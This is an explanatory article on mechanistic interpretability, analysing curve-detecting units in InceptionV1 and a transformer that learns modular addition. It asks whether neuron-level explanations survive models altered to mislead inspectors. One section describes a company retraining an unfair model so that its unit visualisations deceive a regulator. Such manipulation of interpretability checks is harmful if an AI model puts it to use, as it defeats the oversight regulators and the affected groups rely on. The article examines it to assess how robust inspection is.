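# Neuron-level mechanistic interpretability and whether it holds up on models altered to mislead

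## Neurons, circuits and the claim that linking neurons is robust

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain trained neural networks by studying their inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). The usual comparison is with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, because nobody wrote down what the parts of a trained network are for and researchers have to work it out from the numbers. Early work dealt with image classifiers, and much of the field has since moved to language models.

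One approach to interpretability is to find out what each neuron responds to, trace how the neurons connect, and build up an explanation of some larger part of the network. Some people think such explanations are more robust than others because they follow the connections between neurons. It is less clear that they hold up when someone has altered the network to mislead whoever inspects it.

### What a unit computes

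A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of the whole layer are ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights with one row per neuron, b is the list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero.

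Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2×1 − 1×3 − 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The first input excites this neuron and the second inhibits it. Before the ReLU step, the calculation is a weighted sum plus a bias, so we can tell exactly how much each input contributed. When the inputs are 3 and 1, the first adds 6 and the second subtracts 1.

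Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights slides across the image and repeats the same calculation at each position. Each set of weights produces a grid of activations, called a channel, instead of a single number. A channel that detects wheels has high activations wherever a wheel appears. Comparing whole images requires one score per channel, commonly the sum of the squared activations, so a channel with activations 0, 1, 2 and 0 scores 5. A *unit* is either one neuron of a fully connected layer or one channel of a convolutional layer.

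### Finding what a unit responds to

The commonest way to attach a meaning to a unit is activation maximisation, which means finding the input that activates it most:

x* ∈ arg max f(x), for x in X

Here f(x) is the unit's activation on input x, "arg max" picks out the x at which f is largest, and X is the set of inputs to search. If X is a dataset, the researcher runs every image through the network and sorts them by activation, and the highest few are the unit's top-activating images. If X is every possible image, there are too many to sort, so the researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the activation, which produces a synthetic visualisation. Both kinds of picture are called feature visualisations.

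The two-input neuron shows how much the strongest example in a dataset can differ from the strongest possible input. In a dataset of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 0), the activations are 4, 0 and 3, so (3, 1) activates the neuron most. If each input may take any value from 0 to 10, the strongest input is (10, 0), with an activation of 19. That input isn't much like anything in the dataset, but it shows that the second input doesn't help activate the neuron, whereas (3, 1) happens to include some of it.

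*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, makes the same case for images, arguing that optimisation separates what causes a unit to fire from what often accompanies the cause. Without constraints, however, optimisation produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing in the world. Practitioners therefore penalise fine-grained patterns, jitter and rotate the image between steps, or search only among images that a generative model can produce. These choices partly determine what a synthetic visualisation looks like.

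### Linking units

Neither kind of picture shows how units connect to form more complex detectors, as Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*. To see this, researchers read the weights. Suppose the two inputs of the small neuron are themselves units, the first known to respond to wheels and the second to fur. The neuron gives wheels a weight of 2 and fur a weight of −1, so it may well be a vehicle detector.

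*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out this research programme, describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars. The unit responds to wheels in the lower part of the image patch it covers and car windows in the upper part. The weights between two channels form a small grid, so they encode position as well as strength.

Such a structure is a circuit, a subgraph of units and the weights between them that carries out a function someone can describe. The circuit head is the unit whose behaviour the circuit should explain. Olah and colleagues hold circuits to a demanding test: anyone who understands one should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. In the toy case, changing the −1 to +1 should make fur raise the activation instead of lowering it, and the activation on (3, 1) does rise from 4 to 6.

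Ablation, a cruder check, means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what depends on it. Setting the wheel input to zero in (3, 1) drops the activation from 4 to 0, while setting the fur input to zero raises it to 5. In a large network, researchers often overwrite a value with an average, or with the value from a different input, because later layers may never normally receive an exact zero.

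All of this works best when each unit has one describable function, and many units don't. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues note that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

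Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, called a feature, is a weighted mix of units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to InceptionV1's early layers and found that some polysemantic units split into cleaner features.

Single neurons are still a candidate unit of analysis, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models give as sparse a description of the computation as autoencoder features do. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that neurons do not always map to individual, interpretable computations, so they decompose the weights instead. Researchers have not settled which parts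 of a model to link.

### The claim and the doubt

The claim about robustness appears in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2024), an earlier paper with the same first author as the one on visual circuits. In it, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretations "are argued to be robust as they directly link the function of neurons". They cite *Curve Detectors* (2020), in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues study units in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, and *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineer a small network that does modular addition. Nanfack and colleagues doubt that feature visualisation can support complete mechanistic interpretations, because a network's owner can change what the visualisations show while the network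 performs as before.

The claim concerns the links between units, while the doubt concerns the pictures that people use to label the units at either end. An interpretation could withstand the doubt if researchers took a first guess from the pictures and then checked it by other means, but not if it rests on the pictures alone.

The cited works do not give "robust" a single clear meaning. *Curve Detectors* calls the units themselves "fragile and non-robust", because a barely visible change to a drawn curve can shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. Nanda and colleagues run "robustness experiments" to check that the same pattern of learning recurs with other architectures and other prime numbers. They describe their interpretation as "faithful" instead, and support that claim with ablations.

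### What "robust" could mean

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when the model changes but the model's behaviour does not. It is faithful if it matches what the unit or circuit computes, and changes when that computation changes. These two properties can conflict when a change to the model alters the computation but not the behaviour.

A network can add two non-negative numbers using two hidden units. The first unit copies the first input, the second copies the second, and the output adds them, so the input (3, 1) produces hidden activations of 3 and 1 and an output of 4. Suppose somebody edits the weights so that the first hidden unit computes the whole sum and the second always gives 0. The hidden activations become 4 and 0, but the output is still 4, and the two versions agree on every input. An explanation that still describes the first hidden unit as a copy of the first input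 is stable but wrong. A faithful explanation has to change with the edit, so it fails the test of stability.

A changed explanation is therefore weak evidence against a method until one knows how much the unit itself changed. Researchers often measure that with a rank correlation. They rank a large set of images by the unit's activation before and after the change, then score the agreement between the two rankings from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Kendall's correlation is the share of image pairs that kept their order minus the share that flipped, while Spearman's compares the images' positions in the two rankings. Suppose the top image out of 1,000 falls to last place and the rest keep their order. Then 999 of the 499,500 pairs flip, and Kendall's correlation is still 0.996. The unit has hardly changed by that measure, but someone who labels it by its top image alone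 may now give it a different label.

Some authors also speak of stability when the network stays fixed and the data vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the input data or in the settings of the circuit search yield very different circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a search method whose results provably stay the same when someone adds, removes or swaps a limited number of examples. The guarantee does not cover changes to the weights.

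A good faithfulness score is fairly noisy evidence that a circuit is faithful. The usual procedure keeps the circuit, replaces the computation everywhere else in the network, and checks how well the output is preserved. But the remaining parts then receive inputs they would not normally get, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that this can distort the score. On four language-model tasks, in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons between candidate circuits, a standard version of the score gave the better rating to the one that reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well. The percentage depended on the method used to find the circuits.

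"Robust" might also mean that an explanation makes correct predictions on new inputs. Anani and colleagues point out that a circuit found using photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water or in cartoons. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits more harshly, concentrating on the inputs where the circuit differs most from the full model. Good prediction does not guarantee faithfulness either. The explanation "it outputs the sum" is correct for both versions of the adding network on every input, but it doesn't describe what the hidden units do.

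### Altered models and the outside inspector

An adversarial example is an input altered to make an unchanged network err. For instance, a change too slight for a person to notice can make the network label a photograph of a school bus an ostrich. Adversarial model manipulation changes the network's weights instead, by training it further to keep its outputs close to the original ones while changing its explanations. The fragility that *Curve Detectors* reports involves adversarial examples, so it does not show whether an explanation would survive a change of weights.

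Researchers who study their own networks have little reason to worry about this kind of tampering, but an inspector whose interests differ from the builder's has more. Nanfack and colleagues imagine a company whose model performs well but treats groups of people unfairly. Regulations require the company to let a regulator examine the model before release. The regulator looks at the images that most activate individual units and might notice that some units favour one group. So the company trains the model a little further, until the images look balanced but the decisions are as unfair as before.

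The scenario assumes that the company has a set of images labeled with the sensitive attribute, such as gender, and that the regulator does not. A regulator with those labels could measure unfairness in the model's decisions directly and would have less need to look at pictures of units.

The regulator also lacks the original network, which stays with the company. Rank correlations and all other before-and-after comparisons need both versions, so an inspector who has only the finished product cannot test for stability and must judge from one set of weights whether an explanation is faithful. This makes reading the links between units attractive, since those weights produce the network's decisions, but the inspector still has to label the units to interpret the weights. If doctored images lead the inspector to label a wheel unit as a fur detector, the inspector will misinterpret every weight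 leading out of that unit, even after reading each number correctly.

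## Case study of curve-detecting neurons

InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Ten units in an early layer, 3b, respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied these units in *Curve Detectors* (2020) because researchers disagreed about whether a network's units stand for meaningful properties of images. Most people accepted that units in the first layers detect edges, but many doubted that later units detect ears or faces. Curves fall between the two. They are also easy to draw, and their detectors are only a few layers into the network, so researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

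Saying that a unit detects curves could mean several things, and Cammarata and colleagues defend four of them. They argue that curves themselves make the unit fire, rather than something that often appears alongside curves. They also argue that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that it has no important second function, and that the ten units together cover every orientation.

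In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues sort the evidence into seven arguments. Four come from showing images to the network and recording how the neurons respond. The other three come from the weights, so they bear most directly on the claim that linking neurons makes an interpretation robust.

### Synthetic images and photographs

Whenever the researchers optimised images to activate a curve unit, they got curves, even when they also rewarded the optimiser for making the images differ from one another. If the unit responded about equally to curves and dog snouts, some of those images should have shown snouts, so this is good evidence against a second trigger of similar strength. It is also evidence against the unit responding to something that merely accompanies curves. But synthetic visualisations show the unit at its most active, and it might behave differently when it is less active.

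To check, Cammarata and colleagues took unit 3b:379 (channel 379 of layer 3b) and sampled photographs across its whole range. They recorded the total before the ReLU step, which shows how strongly an image excites or inhibits the unit. The average total was about −200, and the unit fired in only 11% of cases. The photographs with the highest totals contained curves like the one in the synthetic visualisation. Weakly positive totals came from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Totals near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

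Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To test this, the contribution of each unit in the previous layer was calculated by multiplying its activation by its weight. Pictures of these contributions showed the curves in the clocks.

Cammarata also labeled more than 800 photographs by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle, or unrelated images. Cammarata did this without seeing the activations, a useful precaution because someone who knows that a photograph excited a "curve detector" can probably find a curve in it. A fixed number of photographs came from each band of activation, so a common second trigger of medium strength should have shown up even if it never appeared among the top-activating images. The categories separated cleanly by activation.

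A fair number of photographs activated the unit although Cammarata had not labelled them as curves. Visualisations of what had contributed to the activation revealed faint curves in many of these photographs. The unit may well have been responding to those curves, but this explanation accounts for apparent counterexamples only after the fact, and it relies on visualisations.

Strong activations are also very rare, and the unit seemed to fire weakly or not at all for most of the curves in the dataset. "Curve Detectors" attributes this partly to labeling errors and declines to calculate what share of all curves the unit catches. Instead, it weights each activation by its size, so that one activation of 100 counts as much as a hundred activations of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The paper treats this as consistent with a curve detector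 that sometimes misfires, though labeling errors and noise would then have to account for a lot of the output.

### Drawn and rotated curves

Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of each curve, so the researchers drew their own curves. These drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The units responded much more to changes in orientation than to changes in radius.

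The curve-detecting neurons might respond to any shape with roughly the right direction. In a test using drawn corners that were rounded off in steps, each neuron responded more strongly as the corner became more like a curve, although it also responded somewhat to straight edges in a narrow range of directions.

Drawings deal with the clock problem better than photographs, because the researcher controls everything in the image and includes nothing else that could excite the unit. However, they only test for alternatives that someone thought to draw, so a unit that responded to both curves and fur would pass every one of these tests.

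The researchers next tested the ten units as a group by rotating photographs that made one unit fire. As a photograph turned, that unit's activation gradually fell and the unit for the next angle began to fire. Ten unrelated shape detectors would not fire in sequence like this, so the test supports the view that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. Their coverage was uneven, with two large gaps at the top of the circle of orientations and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues noted that the layer also contains "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two quite different angles and help to fill the gaps.

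### Reading the weights

The curve units in 3b get most of their useful input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A toy version shows how lines can add up to a curve. Suppose a unit should respond to an arch (∩). Someone who traces an arch from left to right draws a line that rises, levels off and then falls. The unit could take input from three kinds of line detector at three positions, with these weights:

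| Line detector | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falling | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An arch activates the rising detector on the left, the level detector in the middle and the falling detector on the right. If each has an activation of 1, the weighted sum is 3, and a bias of −1 brings it to 2. A bowl (∪) falls, levels off and rises, which gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, or −2 with the bias, and ReLU turns that into 0. A level line gives 1, or 0 with the bias. A sloping straight line gives 1 − 1 = 0, or −1 with the bias.

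So the toy unit's total is positive for arches, 0 or −1 for straight lines and lowest, at −2, for bowls. Unit 3b:379 ranks photographs in much the same order. We can also predict from the table that swapping the rising and falling rows will make the unit respond to bowls instead of arches.

The real weights have the same structure on a larger scale. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each earlier unit to each curve unit. Olah and colleagues looked at the grid that connects an early curve detector to the 3b unit with the same orientation. Its positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. At each point along the curve, an earlier detector at a similar angle excites the unit and one at an opposing angle inhibits it.

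*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares four curve units oriented 90 degrees apart. Each has roughly the same weights as the others, rotated by the corresponding angle. Weights that did something other than detect curves would be very unlikely to have this geometry.

The weights also help detect the unit that responds to both curves and fur. A strong response to fur should show up as large weights from fur detectors, even if nobody thought to draw fur as a test image. The researchers saw no sign of a second cause like that in the weights of the curve units. But they did find many small weights that they could not explain, and these could have a significant combined effect. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say in *Visualizing Weights* that they do not know how much of the units' behavior these small weights account for.

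InceptionV1 squeezes many channels into a few before it applies the five-by-five weights. The squeezed channels are hard to interpret, so researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and study the product, ignoring the ReLU step in between. Voss and colleagues show that multiplying weights across layers can mislead. Some units in 3b detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine-texture detectors two layers back excite such a unit in some images and inhibit it in others. In the product of the weights, the two effects cancel, so the fine-texture detectors appear to have no influence.

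Researchers can also read the outgoing weights. The curve units feed into units in the next layer, 4a, that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. A circle detector, for instance, takes input from curve units of different orientations at the matching places around a ring. If the curve units had an important second function, some later unit unrelated to curves would probably take strong input from them. This argument depends on the later units being labelled correctly.

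To test a prediction, Olah and colleagues also trained a new network on ImageNet, designed so that half of its units had to come in 16 rotated copies. They found curve detectors again, although the network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it. The result suggests that curve detectors are not peculiar to InceptionV1, but it doesn't test the explanation of any particular unit.

### A replacement built by hand

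The most demanding test was to build the circuit from scratch. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial version of the curve detectors. A person set its weights from their understanding of the algorithm, without training it or looking up the original weights. They used a small computer program to fill in about 50,000 parameters for hundreds of units across five layers. The program combined edge detectors into lines and simple curves, then combined those into full curve detectors.

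The researchers then showed both versions the same drawn curves. The artificial units responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. The match was far from complete, because the artificial units didn't work across the variety of colours and textures that the natural ones could handle.

A vague or seriously incomplete explanation would probably have failed this test, since a missing step would have produced units that didn't detect curves. Success shows that the algorithm is sufficient, but not that InceptionV1 uses it, because different hidden units can produce the same outputs, as in the adding network. The original network's weights provide evidence that it does, since they visibly follow the same plan. The two arguments are much more convincing together than either is alone.

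The same researchers also intervened in the trained network itself, though in a different circuit. InceptionV1 has mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other and later combine into a detector for both. When the researchers removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Unlike a replica, this experiment provides direct evidence about what the trained network uses.

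### If the visualisations were worthless

Suppose that synthetic visualisations and top-activating images showed nothing reliable about a unit. Quite a lot of the evidence about curves would survive:

- The hand-labeled photographs would still count, because they cover the whole range of activations. The explanation of the puzzling ones as faint curves would not, since it relies on visualisations.
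- The drawn curves would be unaffected.
- The rotation test would work as before if researchers rotated drawings instead of the photographs that excited each unit.
- The comparison with the hand-built circuit uses drawn curves, so it would stand too, wherever the idea for the circuit first came from.

The evidence from weights is harder to classify. Voss and colleagues compare feature visualisations to the variable names a programmer makes up while reverse-engineering a compiled program. Without the names, the weights are the same numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean. If the rising and falling labels were swapped, the same weights in the toy table would describe a bowl detector.

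Researchers can avoid this problem for curve units. They can also use drawings to identify the line detectors and simple curve detectors, and work backwards to the first layer, whose weights apply directly to pixel colours and need no labels. They could use drawn circles to identify some of the later units.

This gets much harder in deeper layers, because drawing every kind of dog head is much more work than drawing every kind of curve. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to produce dog heads from different angles, but they acknowledge that such methods take a lot of effort for complex features. They expect arguments from weights to remain easy to apply to these features. If so, researchers will rely most on weights in the layers where it is hardest to check what the connected neurons detect.

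The interpretation of the curve units is strong mainly because so many different tests agree. Cammarata and colleagues similarly write that if every perspective leads to the same explanation, they are unlikely to have missed something big. But studying ten units this way took them months, though they had expected it to take a week. They also write that synthetic visualisations and dataset images are together strong evidence of what a unit does, and that they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance.

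Most units have had little study beyond that first glance. The group sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, and gave many of them only a few minutes of attention. Doctored pictures would do far more damage to those quick labels than to the study of curves. However, all of the evidence on curves comes from an unaltered network, and a builder who knew which drawings an inspector planned to use might be able to train the network to pass that test too.

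### Where the claim of robustness comes from

*Curve Detectors* discusses robustness to small changes in the input, which the curve units lack. Cammarata and colleagues add that the problem appears as early as the edge detectors in the second layer. Their drawings varied only in angle and curvature, so they suspect that someone free to change every pixel could cause worse failures. They hope that studying a small circuit in isolation will show how to make neurons more robust, but they do not argue that interpretations are robust because they link the functions of neurons.

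*Curve Detectors* also contains little about the connections between neurons. It describes how the curve units behave, while *Curve Circuits*, by the same authors, describes how they are wired. Nanfack and colleagues cite *Curve Detectors* for a claim about wiring.

The closest argument from this group of researchers is in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues write that it is very difficult to make "robustly true statements" about the behaviour of a whole network. They argue that circuits avoid this problem because a small part of a network is simple enough to investigate rigorously, and that questions about the behaviour of a small enough circuit become questions of mathematics.

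Nanfack and colleagues may have had something like this in mind. But it is an argument that researchers can establish facts about a circuit in a given network. It doesn't imply that the explanation would stay the same if someone retrained the network, or that an inspector would notice any change.

### Units with several meanings

Curve detectors are a favourable case for neuron-level interpretability. Biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out, and a vision system has an obvious need for them. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the four units in their rotation study for their clean weights and even spacing. Some curve units are harder to interpret. Unit 4a:406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the tops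 of cups and pans seen at an angle.

Unit 4e:55 is a more serious difficulty because it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its synthetic visualisations show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the unit isn't detecting some subtle visual property they share. Such a unit doesn't detect any single thing that could be used to interpret its weights.

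The layer 4c car detector described earlier shows how this can interrupt a circuit. In the next layer, the network spreads information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues think this saves space. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still distinguish them. But someone following the circuit forward goes from a unit with an obvious meaning to several that mostly respond to dogs.

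Researchers who study units by hand can also miss some. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) argues that researchers will need automatic methods to find features and circuits in larger models. The method it introduces recovered every unit in the published car circuit and found additional car-detecting units in all three layers it covered, so the original circuit was correct but incomplete.

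### Curves that the neurons missed

In June 2024, Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* revisited the gaps between the angles covered by the curve units. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at angles for which no single unit existed. The network represented those curves in combinations of units, which studying one unit at a time could not reveal.

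For example, the autoencoder divided the double-curve unit 3b:359 mainly into three features. Two responded to a single curve each, while the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew. This fits the idea that the unit stores two separate curves, though the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples.

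*Uncovering Branch Specialization* is one of several later attempts to extend this to deeper layers, where polysemantic units had made circuits hard to trace.

 

Matthew Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on layers 4a to 4e and traced a circuit through three of them. Features for animals facing left and animals facing right feed into a feature for animal faces. That feature then feeds into features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs. Bozoukov presents these as examples of a trend, not a full catalogue. The labels again come from synthetic visualisations and dataset images, so autoencoders may give researchers cleaner features to label without making the labelling method any safer.

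The most recent work on the curve units questions whether separate detectors are the right description. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, found that the curve units all read from a single continuous structure, which it calls a curve manifold. As a curve in the image rotates, the layer's activations move smoothly along this manifold.

A simplified example shows how ten units could read from one such structure. Suppose the layer represents a curve at angle θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, which together give a point on a circle. A unit with a preferred angle φ can use cos φ and sin φ as its weights and −0.5 as its bias. Its activation is then

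ReLU(cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ − 0.5) = ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − 0.5)

This value is highest when the curve is at the preferred angle and falls to zero when the curve is 60 degrees away. Units with different values of φ respond to different angles, as the rotation test found. If no unit has a φ near some angle, a study of the units will show a gap there, even though the circle has no gap. The manifold in InceptionV1 is more complicated than a circle because it has further components that vary faster with the angle.

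An ordinary autoencoder gives each feature one direction, so it tends to break a continuous structure into pieces. Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks, so that one block can represent both a curve's presence and its angle. On artificial data with known structures, their blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each structure, compared with about 53% for the best-matching feature of an ordinary autoencoder.

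If this is right, the 2020 study correctly described what each of the ten units responds to, but those units are part of how the layer represents curves, not all of it. An inspector who checked only those ten could miss a change to the rest of that representation.

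## Case study of a network that adds numbers

The researchers who studied curve units could test only a sample of the photographs a network might be given. Arithmetic allows a cleaner test, because people can try every input and know every right answer. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and wrapping round at some number p, as a clock does at 12. If p is 7, 3 + 6 wraps round from 9 to 2.

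### The task and the network

The researchers' main network adds numbers from 0 to 112, with p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network is a very small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer then mixes the embeddings of a and b in proportions that depend on a and b. The mixture goes through one fully connected layer of 512 units, and a final set of weights converts their activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

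The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had evidently memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

### Adding with waves

The network adds numbers by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, sums that go past the largest number wrap around to the beginning of the range.

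In the first step, the embedding represents a number a by cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the point goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 6 is at (0.62, −0.78).

The second step combines the two points using trigonometric identities. Writing w for 2πk/p, these are:

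cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 3 and 6, the first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) represents the number 2 on the circle.

The third step scores each possible answer c by how closely its own point lines up with that one:

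cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the network can store them as weights. The right answer always scores 1, because a + b − c is then a whole number of turns. In the example, c = 2 scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1. But c = 3 scores cos(2π × 6/7), or about 0.62, which is fairly close. Adding a second frequency widens the gap:

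| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer now leads by 1.60 instead of 0.38. Using several frequencies matters even more when p is 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14 but −0.990 with k = 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies, but scores −0.56 with k = 52. The main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

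### Evidence from weights and ablation

The first clue was that much of the network was periodic. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The attention proportions and unit activations also rose and fell in regular waves as a and b changed. This makes it likely that the network calculates with waves, but it doesn't show which calculation it does.

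The weights that turn activations into scores are better evidence. They form a 113-by-512 table, which could hold 113 unrelated patterns. The researchers reproduced it from just ten, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55% of the table's overall magnitude. Each pattern is paired with one weighted sum of the units' activations. If the explanation is right, these sums should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). Those formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the sums across all input pairs.

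The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each pair of numbers and each possible answer. The scoring formula is a sum of five cosines with just five adjustable coefficients. In a direct test, it explained 95% of the variation in the scores.

Most individual units fitted the account too. For 433 of the 512, a formula using waves of a single frequency, and products of at most two of them, explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. The other 79 did not fit as well. The outgoing weights of each group of units carried the same frequency as the units. For instance, 44 units computed waves with k = 14, and their weights led to scores that varied at the same frequency. This part of the study comes closest to linking the functions of neurons.

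A formula can fit closely and still leave out something the network depends on, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the network. They measured the loss, a penalty that shrinks as the network assigns higher probability to the right answers. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
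| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the units' activations | 0.00000006 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten combinations from the units' activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network did slightly better when the researchers deleted what their explanation left out, which suggests that the deleted parts were mostly noise.

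Ablation can give later layers unfamiliar inputs, but this is less of a concern here than in most ablations, because the scores are just a fixed weighted sum of the units' outputs.

The result also held for four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Each used its own three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. But the formula fitted some variants less well. It explained only 64% of the variation in the scores of a network trained on 80% of the pairs, and 71% to 74% for three networks trained with a random 20% of the units switched off at each step. Nanda and colleagues suggest that those three were simply worse at the task.

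### Progress during training

If the explanation is right, it should also help explain how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues measured two kinds of loss on saved copies of the network from earlier in training. The "restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, which shows how well the wave calculation works by itself. The "excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memory.

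For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the waves. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was starting to depend on the waves. Its loss on the test pairs hardly changed during this time, then dropped suddenly between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar constraint.

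This is good evidence because the researchers derived the explanation from the finished network, and it then resolved a puzzle about earlier stages. It also shows that a network can change a great deal inside while its test results stay the same.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It also notes that researchers typically need to know the finished mechanism before they can define the measures. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

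### Feature visualisation and robustness

Nanda and colleagues plot each unit's activation as a grid covering all 12,769 pairs, and describe the unit by the wave that fits the whole grid. They use no feature visualisation and never label a unit by the inputs that activate it most. Nanfack and colleagues nonetheless cite this study as a case where neuron-level methods such as feature visualisation produced a mechanistic interpretation.

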